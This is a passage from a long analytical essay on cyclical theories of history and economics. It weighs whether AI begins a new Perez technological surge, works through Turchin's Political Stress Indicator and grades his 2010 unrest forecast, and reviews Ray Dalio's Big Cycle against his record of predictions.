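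Those who see a sixth surge already under way tend to emphasize what AI does. In *AI and the Economy*, Zeytoon-Nejad (2026) presents AI as the latest of six waves of innovation because it transforms "cognition itself", whereas digitalization transformed the exchange of information. He doesn't test the claim, and the criterion wouldn't convince Perez that AI is a separate surge, since she describes the whole ICT revolution as the mechanization of mental work. Burnett considers AI the core of a new surge and thinks Perez failed to anticipate it.

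The case for a sixth surge would be stronger if its supporters named the new cheap input. An obvious candidate is machine reasoning, which has become far cheaper since 2022. If companies in every industry redesign their work around cheap reasoning, as they once did around cheap oil, the comparison with plastics will look like an understatement.

Perez (2021), in *A Sustainable Golden Age Could Lie Ahead*, also holds that a new revolution comes together only when the previous one is exhausted, and she thinks ICT still has most of its benefits to deliver. Thompson saw signs of exhaustion in 2021, such as products that saturated their markets within a few years and profits with no obvious place to be invested, but he thought the next revolution might be cryptocurrency. Just Two Things expected a new surge in the late 2020s, probably in biology or materials. Neither chose AI, although ChatGPT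 came out only five months after Just Two Things made its guess. The belief that a sixth surge was due therefore hasn't been much help in identifying it.

The timing of past surges can't settle the dispute either. Perez's starting dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years apart. The average gap of 50 years would put the next start in 2021, but the 95% prediction interval runs from 1973 to 2069.

### What each placement predicts

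The disagreement matters because Perez recommends different policies at different stages. In the early decades, she thinks governments should let investors experiment while protecting the people who lose their jobs and skills. Once markets have tested the technology, she thinks governments should take charge of its direction. Battelle, in *Is AI the "Big Bang" or Merely a "Turning Point"?*, agrees with Perez about AI and notes that technology leaders benefit from arguing that it is a new revolution, because they can then use her theory to ask governments to let them experiment freely.

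Dates for the sixth surge depend on when it began. The table assumes that it started with ChatGPT in 2022 and that, as in the first four surges, the main crash comes 15 to 22 years after the start and the turning point lasts 2 to 14 years.

| | AI belongs to the fifth surge | AI began a sixth surge in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Main crash | Soon, since installation is already very long | About 2037–2044, perhaps with smaller crashes before |
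| Regulation | Governments should direct the technology now | Governments should allow experiments and protect the losers |
| Broad gains | After the crash and reform, possibly in the 2030s | About 2039–2058 |

Dating the sixth surge from 2012, when neural networks made their breakthrough in image recognition, gives a crash in 2027–2034 and broad gains from 2029–2048. These forecasts are almost the same as those for the fifth surge, so a theorist who leaves the starting date open can call AI a sixth surge without predicting anything different. The advice on regulation in both columns concerns only how the gains spread, so it doesn't help a legislator who worries about dangerous uses of AI.

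### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

A crash would do little to settle whether Perez's theory is right or where AI fits in it. In The Irish Times' *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), Perez says she has never seen a golden age without a crash. Labia (2026), in *Take shelter! The wave of AI mania is about to break*, cites record borrowing and circular earnings as signs that one is near. But Warren and Gildea (2026), in *What 300 years of tech booms tell us about AI*, report that three in four of about 200 technology booms that needed a physical build-out ended in a bust, with a median fall in share prices of 58% within three years of the peak. If a crash were certain under Perez's theory and 75% likely otherwise, someone who gave the theory a 50% chance should raise that only to 57% after a crash. Thompson notes that there were many smaller bubbles between 1971 and the dot-com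 crash, so a crash in the next few years would also be compatible with a sixth surge.

It is also unclear how large the crash would have to be to mark the turning point. The Irish Times' *Are we ready for the AI bubble bursting?* (2026) includes a picture caption about a record fall of 3,737.67 points in Taiwan's share index, but nobody seems to regard that fall as the turning point. The Nasdaq lost more than three-quarters of its value after 2000, and Perez holds that even this crash and the 2008 crisis together were not enough.

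The absence of a crash would be more informative. Warren and Gildea estimate that revenue from AI infrastructure covers 143% of the yearly cost of the data centres now in service, whereas companies in past busts built capacity before they had enough paying customers. To cover the cost of the data centres committed for the next two years, revenue would have to grow by 64% a year. If it does, and other industries then become more productive without a crash or major reforms, that would be strong evidence against Perez's placement. It would also be strong evidence against the idea of a sixth surge that began in 2022, because broad gains would have arrived decades early. It would support Thompson's view that deployment was already under way, or the view that AI doesn't follow the pattern at all.

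Evidence from 2025, however, suggested that the gains were not broad. The Irish Times mentions an MIT report in which 95% of surveyed companies were getting no return on their investments in generative AI. This fits an installation period, but it fits the middle of an overlong fifth surge as well as it fits the beginning of a sixth. The evidence is also old, given how much the technology has improved since.

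Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta, all leaders of the ICT revolution, are paying for much of the AI construction. Their spending is consistent with AI being either a late part of that revolution or the start of the next one. If AI is a late part, companies that mastered the earlier stages should be good at it. But Perez's 2002 book also describes mature companies that pile up money they can't invest profitably and finally turn to truly new technologies, which is how she thinks the next revolution begins.

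A better test is whether these companies can absorb AI without changing how they work. Perez says that a new revolution overturns managers' "common sense" about how to compete, so firms that succeeded under the old rules resist it. If the current leaders still dominate in several years, and most businesses use AI as a feature of software they already had, she will have been right to compare it to plastics. If new companies organized around machine reasoning displace them in many industries, AI will look much more like the start of a sixth surge, even though it runs on chips from the fifth.

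## Secular cycles and the forecast of unrest in the 2010s

In 2010 Peter Turchin predicted in the journal *Nature* that the next decade would probably bring growing instability to the United States and western Europe. Protests and riots then became much more common. Few dated forecasts by cyclical theorists have come true as clearly. Unlike Strauss and Howe, who added up the lengths of eras, Turchin measured wages, elites and public finances and calculated how much pressure they put on the political system.

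### From Goldstone to Turchin

Structural-demographic theory began with the American sociologist Jack Goldstone, who compared revolutions to earthquakes in a 1991 book on early modern rebellions. Strain builds up slowly along a fault until a sudden slip releases it, and geologists can measure the strain but can't predict the slip. The trigger for a revolution might be a new tax or a death in police custody, but Goldstone thought the underlying strain explained more than the trigger did.

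In a farming society, the strain builds roughly as follows. The population grows faster than the supply of land, so rents rise and wages fall. Landowners profit, and their numbers grow until too many well-born sons are competing for the same estates and offices. The state has more officials and soldiers to pay but meets more resistance to its taxes. By the time the state runs out of money, ordinary people are angry and some disappointed members of the elite are ready to lead them.

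Turchin and the Russian historian Sergey Nefedov extended this account into a cycle. War and disease shrink the population and the elite, wages recover, the state regains control, and growth begins again. A full cycle takes two or three centuries. *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade* (Turchin and Korotayev, 2020) identifies competition within the elite as the most important cause of breakdown. In many golden ages, only the elite prospered while most people lived on low wages, so poverty alone doesn't bring down a state. Better living standards also don't end a crisis while too many people are still competing for elite positions.

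Turchin and Korotayev list about twenty crises that researchers have studied in this way, from the late Roman Republic to the Arab Spring in Egypt. They admit that Goldstone's first tests were partly circular, because he had used the same data to build the theory, but most of the later tests used new cases. No other theory of cycles discussed so far has as many retrodictions to support it. However, nearly all the cases are upheavals. If the same pressures were just as high in many quiet periods that nobody studied, they would be useless for forecasting. Britain in the 1840s, which had the Chartist protest movement but no revolution, is a rare exception, and the theory needs many more tests like it.

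### The Political Stress Indicator

Turchin set out the American model in detail in *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability* (2013). Its output is the Political Stress Indicator (PSI), which has the symbol Ψ:

Ψ = MMP × EMP × SFD

Mass mobilization potential (MMP) measures the pressure from ordinary people:

MMP = (1/w) × (N_urb/N) × A₂₀₋₂₉

- w is the relative wage, a worker's wage divided by GDP per person. It falls whenever wages grow more slowly than the economy, even if workers can buy more than before.
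- N_urb/N is the share of the population N that lives in cities, where crowds gather easily.
- A₂₀₋₂₉ is the share of the population aged 20 to 29, the usual age of rioters and revolutionaries.

Elite mobilization potential (EMP) measures competition at the top:

EMP = (1/ε) × E/(sN) = e/(sε)

- E is the number of people in the elite, and e = E/N is that number relative to the population.
- ε is the average elite income divided by GDP per person.
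- s is the number of government employees per head of population, which stands for the supply of positions.

State fiscal distress (SFD) combines debt with distrust:

SFD = (Y/G) × (1 − T)

- Y/G is the national debt Y divided by GDP, G.
- T is the share of people who trust the state. For the United States, Turchin used a poll that asks how often people trust the government in Washington, and counted "some of the time" and "never" as distrust.

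Two more equations connect the elite to the workers. The first gives elite income:

ε = (1 − wλ)/e

Here λ is the share of the population in the labour force, so wλ is the share of GDP that goes to workers. The elite divide the rest, and each gets less when there are more of them. The second equation gives the growth of the elite over time:

de/dt = μ₀(w₀ − w)/w

When w is below a level w₀, employers and owners keep more of what workers produce, and more people become rich enough to join the elite. When w is above w₀, the elite shrinks. The constant μ₀ sets how fast the elite grows or shrinks.

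The PSI has no natural unit. It can show that pressure has doubled since 1960, but not how likely a riot or a civil war is. The trust term is also open to question, because people may lose trust in a government after unrest as well as before it.

Turchin calculated e for the United States from wages, using the equation above with constants he had estimated from data, rather than counting elites such as graduates or lawyers each year. Elite overproduction therefore enters the American index mostly as a delayed effect of low wages.

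### What a fall in wages does

The numbers in this example don't describe any real country. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the relative wage w falls from 1.0 to 0.9, while everything outside these equations stays the same.

MMP depends on 1/w, so it rises by 11%. Workers' share of GDP falls from 50% to 45%, which leaves 55% for the same number of elites. They are richer and have less reason to fight one another, so EMP falls by 9%. Together, these changes raise Ψ by only 1% (1.111 × 0.909 = 1.01).

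The larger effect comes later. Substituting the formula for ε into EMP gives

EMP = e²/(s(1 − wλ))

so EMP varies with the square of elite numbers. A larger elite means both more rivals for each office and a smaller income for each rival. Suppose also that w₀ is 1.0, and that μ₀ is large enough for this fall in wages to add 1.1% of the original elite each year.

| Index, start = 100 | Just after the fall | After 10 years | After 20 years |
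|---|---|---|---|
| MMP | 111 | 111 | 111 |
| Elite numbers (e) | 100 | 111 | 122 |
| EMP | 91 | 112 | 136 |
| Ψ | 101 | 125 | 151 |

Wages fell only once, but the pressure keeps building as long as they stay low. Raising w halfway back to 1.0 would slow the growth of the elite, and raising it all the way would keep the elite at its new size. The elite would shrink only if w rose above w₀ and stayed there for years. American wages had lagged behind the economy since the 1970s, so Turchin could forecast unrest even while the country was fairly calm.

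### The forecast and its assessment

Turchin (2020), in *The Science behind My Forecast for 2020*, recalls that whenever he gave a talk about past societies, someone asked where we are in the cycle now. He began collecting American data in 2006 or 2007. When *Nature* asked scientists in early 2010 what they expected from the next decade, he already had a working model, and its results for the United States scared him. *Nature* gave him very little space, and he did not publish the full details until 2013, so readers in 2010 could not check his calculation.

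Turchin called the 2010s "likely to be a period of growing instability" in both the United States and western Europe. Turchin and Korotayev finished checking this forecast in January 2020. They used the Cross-National Time-Series Data Archive, which counts events in more than 200 countries. The archive counts a peaceful gathering of at least 100 people against the government as a demonstration, and a violent clash involving more than 100 as a riot. They left out purges, revolutions and major government crises because these are too rare in rich democracies to show a trend.

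In the United States, demonstrations and riots peaked in the late 1960s, then stayed low until 2010, after which both became about ten times as frequent. In Britain, unrest peaked in the early 1980s, but it also fell very low before 2010 and then rose sharply. France, Italy and Spain followed a similar course after 2010. Turchin and Korotayev left out Germany because its reunification in 1990 complicates the comparison.

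Turchin's forecast was a real success. Violent unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country, so anyone who extended the trend or expected no change would have been wrong. Most forecasters in the Forecasting Research Institute's study failed to beat those two crude rules. Steven Pinker's 2011 bestseller about the decline of violence was closer to the conventional view than Turchin's forecast was.

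The kind of unrest that occurred is weaker support for Turchin's forecast. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations were five times as frequent as riots after 2010, whereas riots had dominated the peak in the 1960s. In Britain, riots were about twice as common as demonstrations in the early 1980s, but demonstrations later became much more common than riots. Turchin's theory is about collective violence, state breakdown and civil war. A rise in peaceful protest might be an early stage of these, or it might mean that people have found a safer way to object.

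The tenfold figure also needs some caution, because a march of a million people and a gathering of 100 each count as one demonstration. Turchin and Korotayev compared the archive with a separate database of American political violence and found similar broad trends, but that comparison stops in 2010, when the rise begins. Few people would doubt that unrest grew after 2010, but the exact size of the increase depends on one archive, whose compilers admit to various biases.

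### How much credit the theory deserves

The man who made the forecast graded it himself, together with another supporter of the theory. They published their data and code, which makes this less worrying. A bigger problem is that the forecast gave no probability or size for the increase. Unrest would have been "growing" whether it rose by 20% or tenfold, so the forecast deserves credit for the direction but not the size.

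Suppose a reader in 2010 gave the theory a 10% chance of being right, and the theory, if right, made a rise in unrest certain. If the reader thought unrest was otherwise equally likely to rise or fall, the rise that followed should increase their confidence in the theory to about 18%. If they thought a rise was otherwise only 30% likely, their confidence should increase to about 27%. These are worthwhile gains, but a forecast of direction can't provide much more.

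Turchin had another reason to expect trouble around 2020. He has found a shorter cycle in American violence, which he calls the "fathers-and-sons" cycle. It lasts about 50 years, with peaks around 1870, 1920 and 1970. This cycle isn't part of structural-demographic theory, and anyone who knew its dates could have forecast a peak around 2020 without the theory's equations by adding 50 years to 1970.

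Turchin and Korotayev give several reasons for leaving this cycle out of the model. Chinese data don't show it, while structural pressures operate in every known state. There was also no American peak around 1820, which they attribute to favourable conditions at the time. They add that the 2010 forecast came from the simpler model, and that including the shorter cycle afterwards would contaminate the test. That last reason is a good one, but it doesn't help us decide whether structural pressures or the shorter cycle explain the forecast's success, because both implied unrest in the same decade.

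Their more general reply is that a forecaster should measure the pressures rather than count the years since the last outbreak of violence. This is the right answer to someone like Howe, and it suggests a way to tell the two explanations apart. The 50-year cycle implies that unrest should fade during the late 2020s and 2030s whatever happens to wages or debt, whereas structural-demographic theory implies that new triggers will keep appearing until the pressures are reversed. If unrest fades while the PSI stays high, the 50-year cycle will look like the better guide.

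In a postscript about the pandemic and the protests over the killing of George Floyd, Turchin and Korotayev wrote that violent periods usually last for many years, with a median of 10 to 15. Even this test would therefore take many years, because a few more years of quiet or violence would neither refute nor confirm the theory.

Later descriptions of the forecast are more precise than the original sentence in *Nature*, which mentioned neither a peak nor an outbreak in a particular year. Turchin wrote in UConn Today that his model had indicated a peak of instability and political violence "in the 2020s". By 2025, the abstract of Orlandi and Turchin's *A Structural-Demographic Analysis of Japan* described the forecast as one of an outbreak in 2020 itself.

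### Britain, Poland and Japan

Turchin and Korotayev count Britain as a second success for the model. *Modeling Social Pressures Toward Political Instability in the United Kingdom after 1960* (Ortmans, Mazzeo and Meshcherina, 2017), which Korotayev also worked on, applied Turchin's version of the model to Britain and found that pressures had developed much as they had in the United States over the same period. The 2010 forecast covered western Europe, so Turchin can claim the result, but nobody had published a British PSI before the unrest began, and this study appeared several years afterward.

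There was no full model for France, Italy or Spain. Turchin and Korotayev remark on how similar the five countries were after 2010, given how different their earlier peaks had been. A sceptic might attribute this similarity to a common cause, such as the aftermath of the financial crisis or the spread of smartphones, rather than to five separate build-ups of pressure that happened to peak at the same time. Users of the PSI acknowledge that it leaves out influences from abroad.

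Stachowiak and Pasek (2025), in *Political Stress Index of Poland*, improved on earlier studies by measuring the elite component directly from present-day data instead of simulating it. Researchers could use such an index to test whether elites grow in number when relative wages fall, which is an assumption built into the American version.

The Japanese study should eventually be the best test. Orlandi and Turchin calculate the pressures from the 1990s to the present and project them to 2050 under several scenarios, with and without reforms. They also plan to compare the theory's causes of instability with those that other theories propose. They published the method in September 2025 and intend to check the predictions ten years later. Japan is a good choice because it has had so little unrest. If the index for Japan rises and no unrest follows, that will be strong evidence against the theory.

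A high PSI would still not indicate what kind of crisis to expect. Hoyer, Holder and colleagues (2024), who include collaborators of Turchin, examined 168 past crises in *All Crises are Unhappy in their Own Way* and concluded that there is no typical one. Consequences such as civil war, epidemics and constitutional reform did not tend to occur together, and a society's size or religion was little help in predicting them. Turchin (2025), in *How Do Societies End "End Times"?*, argues that a society heading for crisis is very hard to deflect, but that the crisis can end in many ways. He compares the society to a heavy ball rolling down a narrow valley that opens out at the bottom. Hoyer and colleagues (2025) studied four societies that escaped the worst through reform, including England and Russia in the mid-nineteenth century.

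### A rival forecast

Zeng, Blank and Schroeder (2025), in *Using AI to model future societal instability*, expect instability to come from ageing populations instead. As the share of people of working age shrinks, tax revenue falls while pensions and health care cost more. In China this share is due to fall by about 15 percentage points between 2010 and 2050, compared with at most about four in the United States. They forecast a fiscal crisis in China between 2029 and 2050, and stability in the United States, which can borrow more easily because other countries want dollars.

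They point out that elite overproduction ought to be a greater danger in China too, since the share of Chinese people with a university education is rising steeply. They also doubt that it causes crises, because poorly paid people with high status, such as many artists and teachers, have long existed without destabilizing politics.

Their own model simply extends the last three years' ratio of revenue to spending in a straight line to 2050, and it shows no great change in any of the four countries they study. Their forecast of a Chinese crisis rests on the argument about ageing, not on this model. They also asked the chatbot Claude for a forecast and thought it overlapped with theirs, but Claude's figures show China's deficit shrinking slightly, from 9% of GDP to 8%.

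The two theories make different predictions about the United States, so events could favour one over the other, but their proponents disagree about what would count as evidence. Zeng and colleagues don't regard Donald Trump's rise or European populism as a crisis, and by "instability" they mean political tensions that may grow gradually. A fair test would need both sides to agree on a measure beforehand.

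### Who belongs to the surplus elite?

Critics have mostly attacked the idea of elite overproduction. In *There Is No Surplus Elite in America*, the political scientist Yascha Mounk accepts an older version of the idea. In 1960, South Korean law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates as the profession could absorb. Mounk agrees that a mismatch on this scale can destabilize a country, but denies that anything similar has happened in the United States.

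Mounk accuses Turchin of switching between two meanings of "elite". If the word means everyone with a degree, the American elite is doing well. The median household income of people with a bachelor's degree was $117,600 when Mounk wrote, compared with $80,610 for all households, and recent graduates were no more likely to be in jobs below their qualifications than thirty years earlier. If "elite" means people in rare positions such as professorships or high office, there have always been too many candidates. Francis Fukuyama has also complained that Turchin's definition sometimes includes the top 1%, sometimes the top 10% and sometimes every professional.

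The complaint is fair, and a contributor to Leiter Reports (2023), a philosophy blog, adds that many professionals now have less independence than Turchin's label suggests. Around 1960 most American lawyers worked alone or in small firms, but 42% now work for one of the 250 biggest firms or another large institution. It is hard to say whether such a lawyer has joined the elite or failed to.

Mounk is less convincing when he objects that Trump's new voters are mostly working-class people, not frustrated academics. In Turchin's theory, ordinary people supply the numbers and a "counter-elite" supplies the leaders, so working-class voters count toward mass mobilization potential (MMP). Mounk also points out that in Turchin's data for four northern states, riots and similar events peaked around 1825 to 1835, while the model would predict a peak shortly before the Civil War. This is a problem for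 the theory, but it also shows that a count of riots can be a poor measure of the danger of war. The assessment of the 2010 forecast relied on a similar count.

Newer figures are worse for graduates than the ones Mounk used. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *42% of America's recent college grads are working jobs that don't need a degree* that the unemployment rate for recent American graduates was 5.7% in June 2026, against 4.1% for all workers. From 1990 to 2018, recent graduates had a higher unemployment rate than workers in general in only eight months. Since January 2021, their rate has been higher every month. Their underemployment rate, at 42%, was slightly below its pandemic-era high.

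These figures support Turchin's account of the present better than his account of the 2010s, because recent graduates lost their usual advantage mainly after the unrest had grown. An oversupply of highly educated people is also an old problem in the United States. In *Elite Overproduction and the Future of the Humanities*, the historian Steven Mintz (2026) recalls that the economist Allan Cartter warned of a glut of doctorates in 1976, and that more than three decades of low unrest followed. Mintz thinks the fate of educated people has depended less on their numbers than on whether institutions could use them.

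The argument has been especially lively in France, where violence broke out in Paris in October 2026 and several newspapers turned to Turchin for an explanation. The sociologist Monique Dagnaud (2026), in *Jeunesse*, had already questioned whether disappointed graduates were the main source of radicalism among the young, noting that nine in ten people with a master's-level degree had a job six years after finishing their education. A graduate can have a job and still feel cheated by it, so her figure doesn't settle the matter. But the French school pupils who walked out that autumn were too young to be surplus graduates, and they were protesting about teacher shortages, crowded classrooms and the system that allocates university places.

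In late October *Le Monde* published an article on sociologists' objections to the theory. According to the summary in *Work on Structural-Demographic Theory*, a page on Turchin's website, Turchin used the article to oppose restricting access to universities. Although he warns about too many degrees, this position fits his model, in which the elite grows because wages lag behind the economy, so restricting access would not address the cause.

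A reader of Turchin's blog quotes Goldstone as saying that he had understated the role of ideology in causing revolutions. To revolt, people also need a story in which their rulers are evil and change is possible. The PSI has no term for this, and there is no obvious way to measure it.

### When AI replaces workers, and then graduates

Turchin applied the theory to AI in a blog post, *When A.I. Comes for the Elites*. He begins with the horses of the United States, whose number fell from 21 million in 1900 to 3 million in 1960 because cars and tractors replaced them. The horses could do nothing about it. American men without degrees have done better, but their real wages have stagnated since the late 1970s. Turchin thinks they have lacked the organization to do much more than vote for populists.

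He expects people with advanced degrees to be far more dangerous when machines displace them, because they have the skills and connections to organize. Lawyers worry him most. Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all had legal training. In the United States, the number of lawyers per thousand people rose from 1.5 in 1970 to about four in 2010. Starting salaries for law graduates had split into two groups, with about a quarter of reported salaries near $190,000 and about half near $60,000. Goldman Sachs estimated that AI could automate 44% of legal work, which suggested to him that many more graduates would end up in the lower-paid group or without a job. He predicted a "huge destabilizing shock" over about a decade. An article in Small Wars Journal (2025) made a similar argument about more advanced AI and described the possible political consequences as catastrophic.

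The equations give a different result. In the earlier illustration, λ was 0.5 and w was 1.0. If AI then raises GDP per person by half while wages and the national debt stay the same, the relative wage w falls to 0.67, so MMP rises by 50%. But the elite now have two-thirds of GDP to share, which lowers EMP by 25%, and the debt falls by a third relative to GDP. Together, these changes lower Ψ by 25%.

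If the elite now grows by 5% of its original size each year, with the same constants as before, Ψ would rise back above its starting level after about three years and be 69% above it after ten. A government that watched only the first few years of an AI boom could easily conclude that the danger had passed.

Job losses are harder to represent. The formula for MMP uses the wages of people who have work, so job losses don't affect it unless wages fall too. Suppose a fifth of the labour force gives up looking for work, while GDP and everyone else's wages stay the same. λ falls from 0.5 to 0.4, the elite get a larger share of GDP, and Ψ falls by 17%. Political stress would fall because millions of people had lost their livelihoods, which is absurd. Anyone using the PSI to study AI would have to add unemployment to it.

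The model handles displaced graduates even less well. There are several ways to put them into the equations:

| What AI does | Change in the model | Effect on EMP |
|---|---|---|
| Replaces a tenth of government employees | s falls by 10% | Rises by 11% |
| Moves income from lawyers to the owners of AI companies | None, because ε is an average for the whole elite | None |
| Pushes a tenth of the elite into ordinary jobs | e falls by 10% | Falls by 19% |

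Only the first of these produces the effect Turchin warns about. The second describes the division between winners and losers that he sees among lawyers, but the model can't represent it. In the third, displaced graduates reduce unrest by leaving the elite, which is the opposite of his argument. This happens because E counts people who have elite incomes, while his argument is about people who expected such incomes but don't have them.

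A better model would count aspirants and positions separately. If the number of aspirants stayed the same while AI halved the number of positions, competition would double, as Turchin expects. Researchers could estimate both numbers from graduation and employment records and state in advance how much unrest they expect at a given ratio of aspirants to positions.

In the comments under the blog post, Turchin agreed with a reader that the number of Americans in their twenties had peaked in the late 2010s and was declining, which lowers MMP and should reduce unrest. But he replied that the youth bulge is not the most important cause of instability. Asked what a society could do with its surplus elites, he suggested state-created jobs, leaving the rat race, stopping the flow of wealth from workers to the rich and, perhaps not entirely seriously, colonizing the Solar System.

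## Cycles of debt and world power

State debt is one of the three pressures in Turchin's index. Ray Dalio, who founded the hedge fund Bridgewater Associates, puts debt at the centre of his theory and combines it with the rise and fall of great powers. Political scientists had studied that rise and fall for decades before him, and one school dropped the idea that the cycle has a fixed length.

### How the Big Cycle works

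According to Dalio (2026), in *I’ve studied 500 years of history*, monetary, domestic political and international orders rise and break down together in a "Big Cycle". The six stages come from Dalio (2021), in *Principles for Dealing with the Changing World Order*, and with the debt mechanism added they run roughly as follows:

1. A new order begins, usually after a war or revolution, and its leaders consolidate power.
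2. They build a bureaucracy and a system for allocating resources.
3. The country enjoys peace and prosperity, and borrowers can easily service their debts.
4. Success leads to excess. Debts grow faster than incomes, and the gap between rich and poor widens.
5. Interest payments squeeze out other spending, and the government has to sell more bonds than investors want. The central bank creates money to buy the rest, so creditors worry about the currency and move into gold. Populists on the left and right refuse to compromise, while a rival power challenges the leader.
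6. Civil war, revolution or a great-power war destroys the old order, along with much of the debt.

The debt part is ordinary arithmetic. Let *b* be government debt as a share of GDP, *r* the interest rate, *g* the growth of GDP before adjusting for inflation, and *p* the deficit before interest payments, also as a share of GDP. Next year's debt ratio is then

b′ = b(1 + r)/(1 + g) + p

If debt is 100% of GDP, the interest rate is 3.5%, growth is 4% and the deficit before interest is 3% of GDP, the debt ratio rises to 102.5% in a year. With growth of 2%, it rises to 104.5%, and with growth of 7%, it falls to 99.7%. The crisis comes when lenders lose confidence, and the equation doesn't predict when that will happen.

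In a March 2026 article, Dalio placed the United States in Stage 5. He gave three markers: rising government debt and foreign conflicts that drive money into gold, gaps in wealth and values that feed populism, and a shift from one dominant power to conflict among several. He pointed to the price of gold, the president's deployment of troops to American cities, and strains in NATO. These developments are real, but he didn't say how much debt or how wide a gap would be enough for Stage 5.

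### Which stage, and how long?

Exactly a month earlier, Dalio had announced that Stage 6 had begun. Angelo (2026), in *Ray Dalio warns of ‘great disorder’ period for world economy*, noted that he had never said this about the United States before. Business Today's *Every world power has its time in the sun* (2026) quotes him as saying "we are in the Stage 6 part of the Big Cycle". The March article puts all the orders in Stage 5 together, which makes it hard to reconcile the two statements by saying that only the international order has broken down so far. The discrepancy matters because the last Stage 6 in Dalio's account, from 1929 to 1945, included the Depression and the Second World War.

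The length of the cycle is just as imprecise. Dalio's March figure was about 75 years, "give or take about 30". Counted from 1945, that range puts the breakdown between 1990 and 2050. If such breakdowns happened at random, once every 75 years on average, the chance of at least one in a 60-year window would be 55%. Counting from 1929, when the last breakdown began, moves the window to between 1974 and 2034.

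Dalio also uses a longer cycle. Business Today reports that he counts three big cycles of conflict in Europe since 1500, averaging about 150 years each. Adding 150 years to 1945 gives 2095. He can fairly say that different things have different cycles, but anyone who can choose between periods of 75 and 150 years, with a margin of 30 years, will usually find one that fits.

### Dalio's record before the AI boom

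Dalio's interest in history began with a wrong prediction in 1971, when he was a young clerk at the New York Stock Exchange. He expected shares to fall after President Nixon stopped exchanging dollars for gold, but they rose. Gulf News' *Dubai* reports that he later found a similar episode in 1933, and that he credits this kind of study with helping him anticipate the 2008 crisis and the European debt crisis.

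Others, including Columbia Business School, also credit Dalio with predicting the 2008 financial crisis. Conversations with Tyler's *Ray Dalio on Investing, Management, and the Changing World Order* records his view that American inflation would not be transitory. A Wealth of Common Sense's *Predicting a Financial Crisis* (2025) quotes his account of wrongly telling newspapers, television viewers and Congress in 1982 that a depression was coming. Hedge Fund Alpha describes a similar article he wrote for *Barron's* in 1992. The warnings from 2015 to 2018 come from Real Investment Advice's *Ray Dalio Is Predicting a Financial Crisis Again*, whose list is meant to show his mistakes and so leaves out his successes.

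| Date | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1982 | A depression | A long boom in shares began that year |
| October 1992 | The country is already in a depression, and growth will grind to a halt | The economy grew until 2001 |
| Before 2008 | A debt crisis | Correct |
| March 2015 | The Federal Reserve could repeat its mistake of 1937 | No recession for five years |
| January 2016 | The 75-year debt supercycle is ending | Debt kept growing, without a crisis |
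| September 2018 | A downturn in about two years | A recession in February 2020, caused by the pandemic |
| About 2021 | Inflation will last | Inflation reached 9% in 2022 |

Dalio was right about the 2008 crisis and the inflation, and both were important. However, the reporter Rob Copeland, who wrote a critical book about Bridgewater, reviewed Dalio's old interviews and found him giving a reason for impending collapse in almost every year. Someone who warns every year will have warned before every crash. Copeland also says in Rational Reminder's *Episode 292* that Bridgewater's returns were superb until about 2005. Those returns are good evidence of trading skill, but a trader can get rich without a correct theory of the next 75 years, by being slightly better than the market over a few months and cutting losses quickly.

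Dalio made a forecast that is easier to check in his 2021 book, where he estimated that over the next ten years the economy would grow by 1.1% a year in the United States and 4.3% in China. China has grown at close to that rate. The American economy grew by about 2.5% a year from 2022 to 2025, so Dalio's estimate would be right only if it hardly grew from then until 2031.

In *The Coming Great Conflict*, Dalio recalled that in 2020 he had put the chance of some kind of American civil war at about one in three. Writing before the 2024 election, he raised it to more than 50% and was confident that the next year would settle the matter. He expected the losing side to reject the result, but Kamala Harris conceded the day after the election, and Congress certified the result without objection.

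Dalio defined civil war broadly enough to include a nonviolent clash between the states and a fractured central government. Some of the later disputes over troops in American cities might qualify. But in March 2026 he still described those deployments as "pre-civil war", so by his own account civil war hadn't begun.

### What the historical data support

The historian Niall Ferguson, quoted by Rational Reminder, objects that Dalio's approach can't explain the "non-events" it would have wrongly predicted. Dalio's best answer is a chart in his 2021 book that, unlike most tests of Turchin's theory, includes quiet periods. It covers nine great powers over a combined 2,200 years or so and gives the chance of a civil war, rebellion or revolution within five years.

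| Share of economic measures in bad shape | Chance of internal conflict within five years |
|---|---|
| Under 40% | 12% |
| 40–60% | 11% |
| 60–80% | 17% |
| Over 80% | 30% |

The chart supports a modest version of the theory. Conflict was more common only when economic conditions were all bad, and even then it followed just 30% of the time. Dalio's figure of more than 50% for the United States was well above any in his chart. The book lists only 29 conflicts, so the 30% probably depends on a handful of cases.

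The data also have problems. Dalio's *Citations, Bibliography, and Index* says that the death counts in his conflict charts come from online encyclopedias, including Wikipedia and Britannica. These sources are good enough to show that the Thirty Years' War was terrible, but they are much less reliable for comparing small rebellions across five centuries, because the wars that encyclopedias cover well aren't a representative sample. The book's "global" GDP figures for years before 1870 also mostly cover Europe.

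The economist Kenneth Rogoff reaches the same conclusion as Dalio about American finances in a different way. But in *Review of Dalio’s new book*, he says that using centuries of data is not new, and finds it curious that Dalio doesn't cite well-known earlier books, including one by Rogoff.

Ferguson rejects the idea that empires have a life cycle. In TRIGGERnometry's *How Civilizations Collapse* (2025), he points out that Hitler's empire lasted about nine years and Rome's about a millennium, and says people find cycles by "massaging the data". He also recalls that in 1973, when the United States was losing in Vietnam and in the middle of the Watergate scandal, many people thought its decline had begun, but the Soviet Union collapsed instead. The historian Paul Kennedy's 1987 book on the rise and fall of great powers had the same problem, since its law of decline fit the Soviet Union better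 than the United States. Kennedy is Dalio's main role model, according to a favourable review by AIER, an American economic research institute.

Ferguson worries about American debt and considers the country's finances much worse than in 1973, but he and Dalio disagree about whether that debt is part of a recurring sequence. The evidence for such a sequence is thin, because only the Netherlands and Britain have both risen and fallen as issuers of the world's leading currency. Britain devalued the pound in 1949 and 1967 and lost its empire, but it had no revolution at home, so one of the two cases lacks the sequence's domestic breakdown.

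### Modelski and Goldstein on war

George Modelski, a political scientist at the University of Washington, proposed a cycle of world leadership in 1978. In his account, a global war leaves one country with a dominant navy, and that country organizes trade and security. Other states come to resent it, its advantage shrinks, and a new global war determines which country leads next. Each phase lasts roughly a generation.

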